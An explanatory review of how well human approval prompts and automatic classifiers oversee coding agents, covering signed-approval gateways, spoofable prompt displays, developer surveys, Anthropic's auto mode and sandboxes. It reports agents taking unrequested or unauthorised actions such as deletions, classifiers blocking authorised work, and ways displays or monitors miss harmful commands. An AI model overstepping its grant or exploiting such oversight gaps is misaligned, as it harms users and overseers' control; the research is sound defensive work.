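In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues built a system with its own trusted path. The agent sends each request to a gateway on another machine, and the gateway builds the prompt and shows it on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs a hash of the request with a passkey, a secret key kept on the device, and the gateway runs its stored copy of the request. The researchers used a program called Tamarin to prove that, under three stated assumptions, an action can run only if the user approved that same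 action.

The design assumes that a web page from the gateway shows the user the correct action, because the passkey software signs the hash without displaying the action. An attacker who controlled that page could show one action and obtain a signature for another, as in the Bybit theft. The paper acknowledges this, and its proof fails without the assumption. The agent can't reach the page in this design, which is an improvement on a prompt in the agent's own terminal, but the user still has to trust the gateway.

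The phone made no measurable difference in the experiments. A trusted prompt on the agent's own machine stopped the same attacks, apart from differences caused by an option to approve similar requests in advance. But the experiments included no attacks on that machine's display, so they couldn't have shown the phone's main advantage.

Neither this study nor Wang's repeats the GTFOBins and tldr tests, so the prototype's figures still come from one author's work. Some products, including OpenClaw since its repairs, have adopted parts of a similar design. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, Microsoft's toolkit rejected every action that changed after approval. The toolkit also accepts each approval only once.

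Other systems bind the action correctly but display it poorly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases made by agents, ties an approval to the seller's unique identifier, but its sample approval screen shows a name the seller chose, so two sellers can look the same. MCP's elicitation feature, which lets a server ask the user a question through the client, ensures neither correct binding nor accurate display. In one test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went through after the user's side answered "accept".

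## How well people review prompts that are accurate

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. An accurate prompt gives the developer that view. But even if every client met Weng's four conditions, approval would protect developers only as well as they reviewed what the prompt showed.

Suppose an agent asks Ana to approve this command:

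```
mv June.txt archive.txt
```

Suppose an agent asks Ana to approve an `mv` command that renames a file to `archive.txt`. If `archive.txt` already exists, the renamed file replaces it. To save her archive, Ana has to notice what the command is, understand that it can overwrite a file, and decide whether she wants that. Her decision depends on facts outside the command, such as what she asked the agent to do and whether she has another copy. If she got each step right 80% of the time, she would stop only about half of such mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

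### Noticing

People pay less attention to a message the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises the older research on permission requests. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the screens that listed an app's permissions during installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on how they looked and worked.

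Two related effects could make people review approval prompts less carefully. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites Mackworth's finding that people become less vigilant during sustained monitoring, and the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. Most approval prompts are for harmless commands, so they may feel like false alarms to a busy developer.

Recent surveys suggest that developers don't read every prompt closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many respondents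 saved their attention for requests that looked risky, and 76.6% took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it won't catch a harmful command that looks routine.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of the seven types of action in the survey without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

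Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved.

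Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour. They also can't show how many harmful commands people would approve, because approving a harmless command without close review does no damage.

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people review approval prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

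The dangerous command never ran, so the mismatch between the prompt and the actual command was harmless. But the testers had no reason to doubt the prompt, and refusing was the right response to what they saw.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but it could also occur if people who click through prompts quickly reach 50 prompts more often than careful people do. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

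The 13.6% figure combines all three steps. Testers who approved may not have read the command, may not have understood it, or may have decided it didn't matter in a test environment. Developers might take more care with their own files, but they also have deadlines. Several practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed reviewed less under time pressure. Anthropic told Checkmarx in 2025 that users were responsible for reviewing the whole prompt, but its own experiment suggests that many would miss a dangerous command even when nothing is hidden.

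### Understanding

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems coding agents caused with users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. Some of those commands were long and hard to interpret, while others were short but ran a script, such as `python3 setup.py`. The counts come only from reported problems, so they don't measure how often people misunderstand prompts.

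When a command runs a script, reading the command more closely helps only if the developer also opens the script. The client can't always explain the command either. Weng found that a prototype marked 87.0% of ordinary commands as uninspectable.

People may also overestimate how well they understand an agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubted whether agents did what they claimed. The interviewees were less confident than the survey respondents, and several said they understood what they could observe, such as changed files, but not what happened out of view.

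Showing reviewers what an action will do may help them more than showing its text. Wu and colleagues found that, for four of the seven types of action, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes to a file) less often gave approval without close review. The diffs may give them something concrete to check, or careful people may inspect more diffs. A client can show a diff before it edits a file, but many shell commands have no equivalent.

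Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. For Ana's command, the client could check for an existing `archive.txt` and add a line such as "Replaces an existing file. No backup found." Then she would not need to know how `mv` works.

### Deciding

People sometimes approve actions that they didn't ask for, even when the prompt is easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as sending messages and making purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the participant's request.

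One group approved or refused each action separately, and approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request (40.3%). A second group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each type, they chose to allow it, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

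The rules protected people poorly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

Yan counts any action outside the original request as overreach, although some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Because the experiment was a simulation, participants also weren't risking their own money or messages. It therefore shows that people often let an agent go beyond its original task, but it doesn't show that they would accept real harm 40% of the time. Developers may judge differently, though they face the same kind of decision when an agent cleans up files they didn't mention.

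Sometimes a prompt can't contain the information the decision requires because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, that information may lie outside the action itself. An agent might copy a private document into a folder and later publish the folder. Both prompts could be accurate and both steps ordinary, but a developer who had forgotten the first step might not realise that the second would make the document public.

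### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of how well people review commands. If 3 of 100 commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who approved all 3 harmful commands and refused 3 harmless ones. Comparing the rate with the one for plans doesn't show how well people review either, since they can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

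*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that organisations gather better evidence by measuring how long reviewers take, how often they reject or change a proposal, and whether they catch faulty proposals that are planted as a test and blocked before any harm occurs. Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers used the last of these methods.

Many Claude Code users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or have told the client not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be supervising the agent instead of reviewing each action. Supervision can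 stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to prevent a single destructive command.

### Auto mode

Auto mode lets a language model take over most approval decisions in Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, unless the user had already chosen another mode. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. Claude Code allows some low-risk actions, such as reading and searching files, without consulting the model.
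2. For shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more damage, a fast filter decides whether to object. It leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action at greater length and makes the final decision.
4. If the model blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the developer.

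Anthropic refers to the filter and the longer review together as the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's descriptions or the output of its tools, so a misleading description can't influence the verdict. This fits the result from Kodathala and colleagues, whose model approvers did badly when they were given only the agent's own account of an action.

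Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, but with so few actions, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

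Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who skipped prompts but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Its later experiment compared auto mode with the paid testers, who mostly didn't. The published totals give this breakdown of the 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
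| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. If both the tester and auto mode had reviewed each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. But these commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for a classifier to catch than commands whose danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

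In Yan's experiment, automatic review had no such advantage. A third group relied on automatic review, which stopped slightly fewer unrequested actions than the people who approved each action separately, though the difference could be due to chance. The two experiments used different models, people and tasks, and Yan's included actions that a reasonable person might accept.

### Harm in flagged sessions

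Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

A language model rated the harm and the user's request, each from 0 to 10. On the harm scale, 0 meant a reversible action on local files, 7 meant serious damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The two percentages cover harm rated 7 or higher. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every level it tested, but it doesn't report the number of sessions or whether people checked the model's ratings.

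The percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, because they leave out every session that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged sessions (invented numbers) | 100 | 300 |
| Share with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Expected number of such sessions | 6.3 | 7.2 |

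In this example, auto mode has the lower percentage but slightly more harmful sessions. Auto mode's real advantage may be larger than the published percentages show, but we can't tell without the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random. During those months, people had to turn auto mode on, so its users may have had more experience, different employers or different tasks. Someone working on a live database might prefer manual approval because a mistake there could do more serious harm. Some manual-approval users had rules that let many commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have reviewed some of the harmful actions. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with the testers is stronger evidence because auto mode and the testers judged the same commands.

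### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named the exact target, while others were as vague as asking for attention to a "stale job". For each request, fixed rules determined which items the agent could change.

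The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated test environments and recorded 253 actions that changed something:

| | All actions | Actions the classifier evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 253 | 160 |
| Unauthorised actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but the tests measured different things. Anthropic's 17% came from dangerous actions in its employees' ordinary work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets close together to make the decision hard, and they caution against comparing the figures directly. They also didn't test prompt injection.

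Another model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Each request ran only once, and the results describe auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research, and it now misses 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic hasn't reported a new result on the ambiguous requests.

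Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests without permission checks. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks without the checks and 32.8% in auto mode. The gain was small partly because auto mode also stopped work the user had authorised.

Nobody asked people to review those 253 actions. Ana might do better than the classifier because she would probably know which jobs were hers, while the classifier had to infer this from her messages. But she might also approve the wrong job because its name differed from her job's name by one digit.

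### Fewer prompts, automatic review and sandboxes

Showing people fewer prompts could leave them more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks a reviewer to check 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks for five, but its results come from a model of fatigue, not from human reviewers. Anthropic's testers gave the idea some support by refusing dangerous commands more often early in a session. But even then they approved about five in six dangerous commands, and Yan's participants who saw fewer prompts stopped less overreach. Reducing prompts is worthwhile for the time it saves, but there is little evidence that it makes people good reviewers, and it can't help when the prompt is wrong.

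Automatic review doesn't tire, and it can still work when the prompt is wrong if it examines the action that will run instead of the text on the screen. Padding, for example, doesn't remove anything from the tool call. But an automatic reviewer that received the same shortened text as the developer would make the same mistake. It also needs facts that the tool call may leave out, such as where a symbolic link leads.

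Testing provides limited evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. No attack succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

A sandbox's limits apply regardless of what the developer or a classifier has approved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) says Claude Code has an optional sandbox that isolates shell commands from parts of the file system and the network. Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and to folders inside that one. Sandboxing also reduces prompts, by 84% according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite, because actions within those limits need approval less often.

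Of these three measures, a sandbox depends least on the prompt. If a developer approves what looks like an edit to a project file, a properly enforced sandbox can still block the command from overwriting login keys outside the project. But a misleading prompt can defeat the sandbox if the client asks for permission to run something outside it and the developer agrees. Anthropic also considers sandboxes a lot of work to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need network access that weakens the isolation.

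A sandbox allows any change inside its limits, wanted or not. If `archive.txt` is in Ana's project folder, the sandbox will let `mv` overwrite it. A backup would let her recover the file, even if she had approved the command without reading it.
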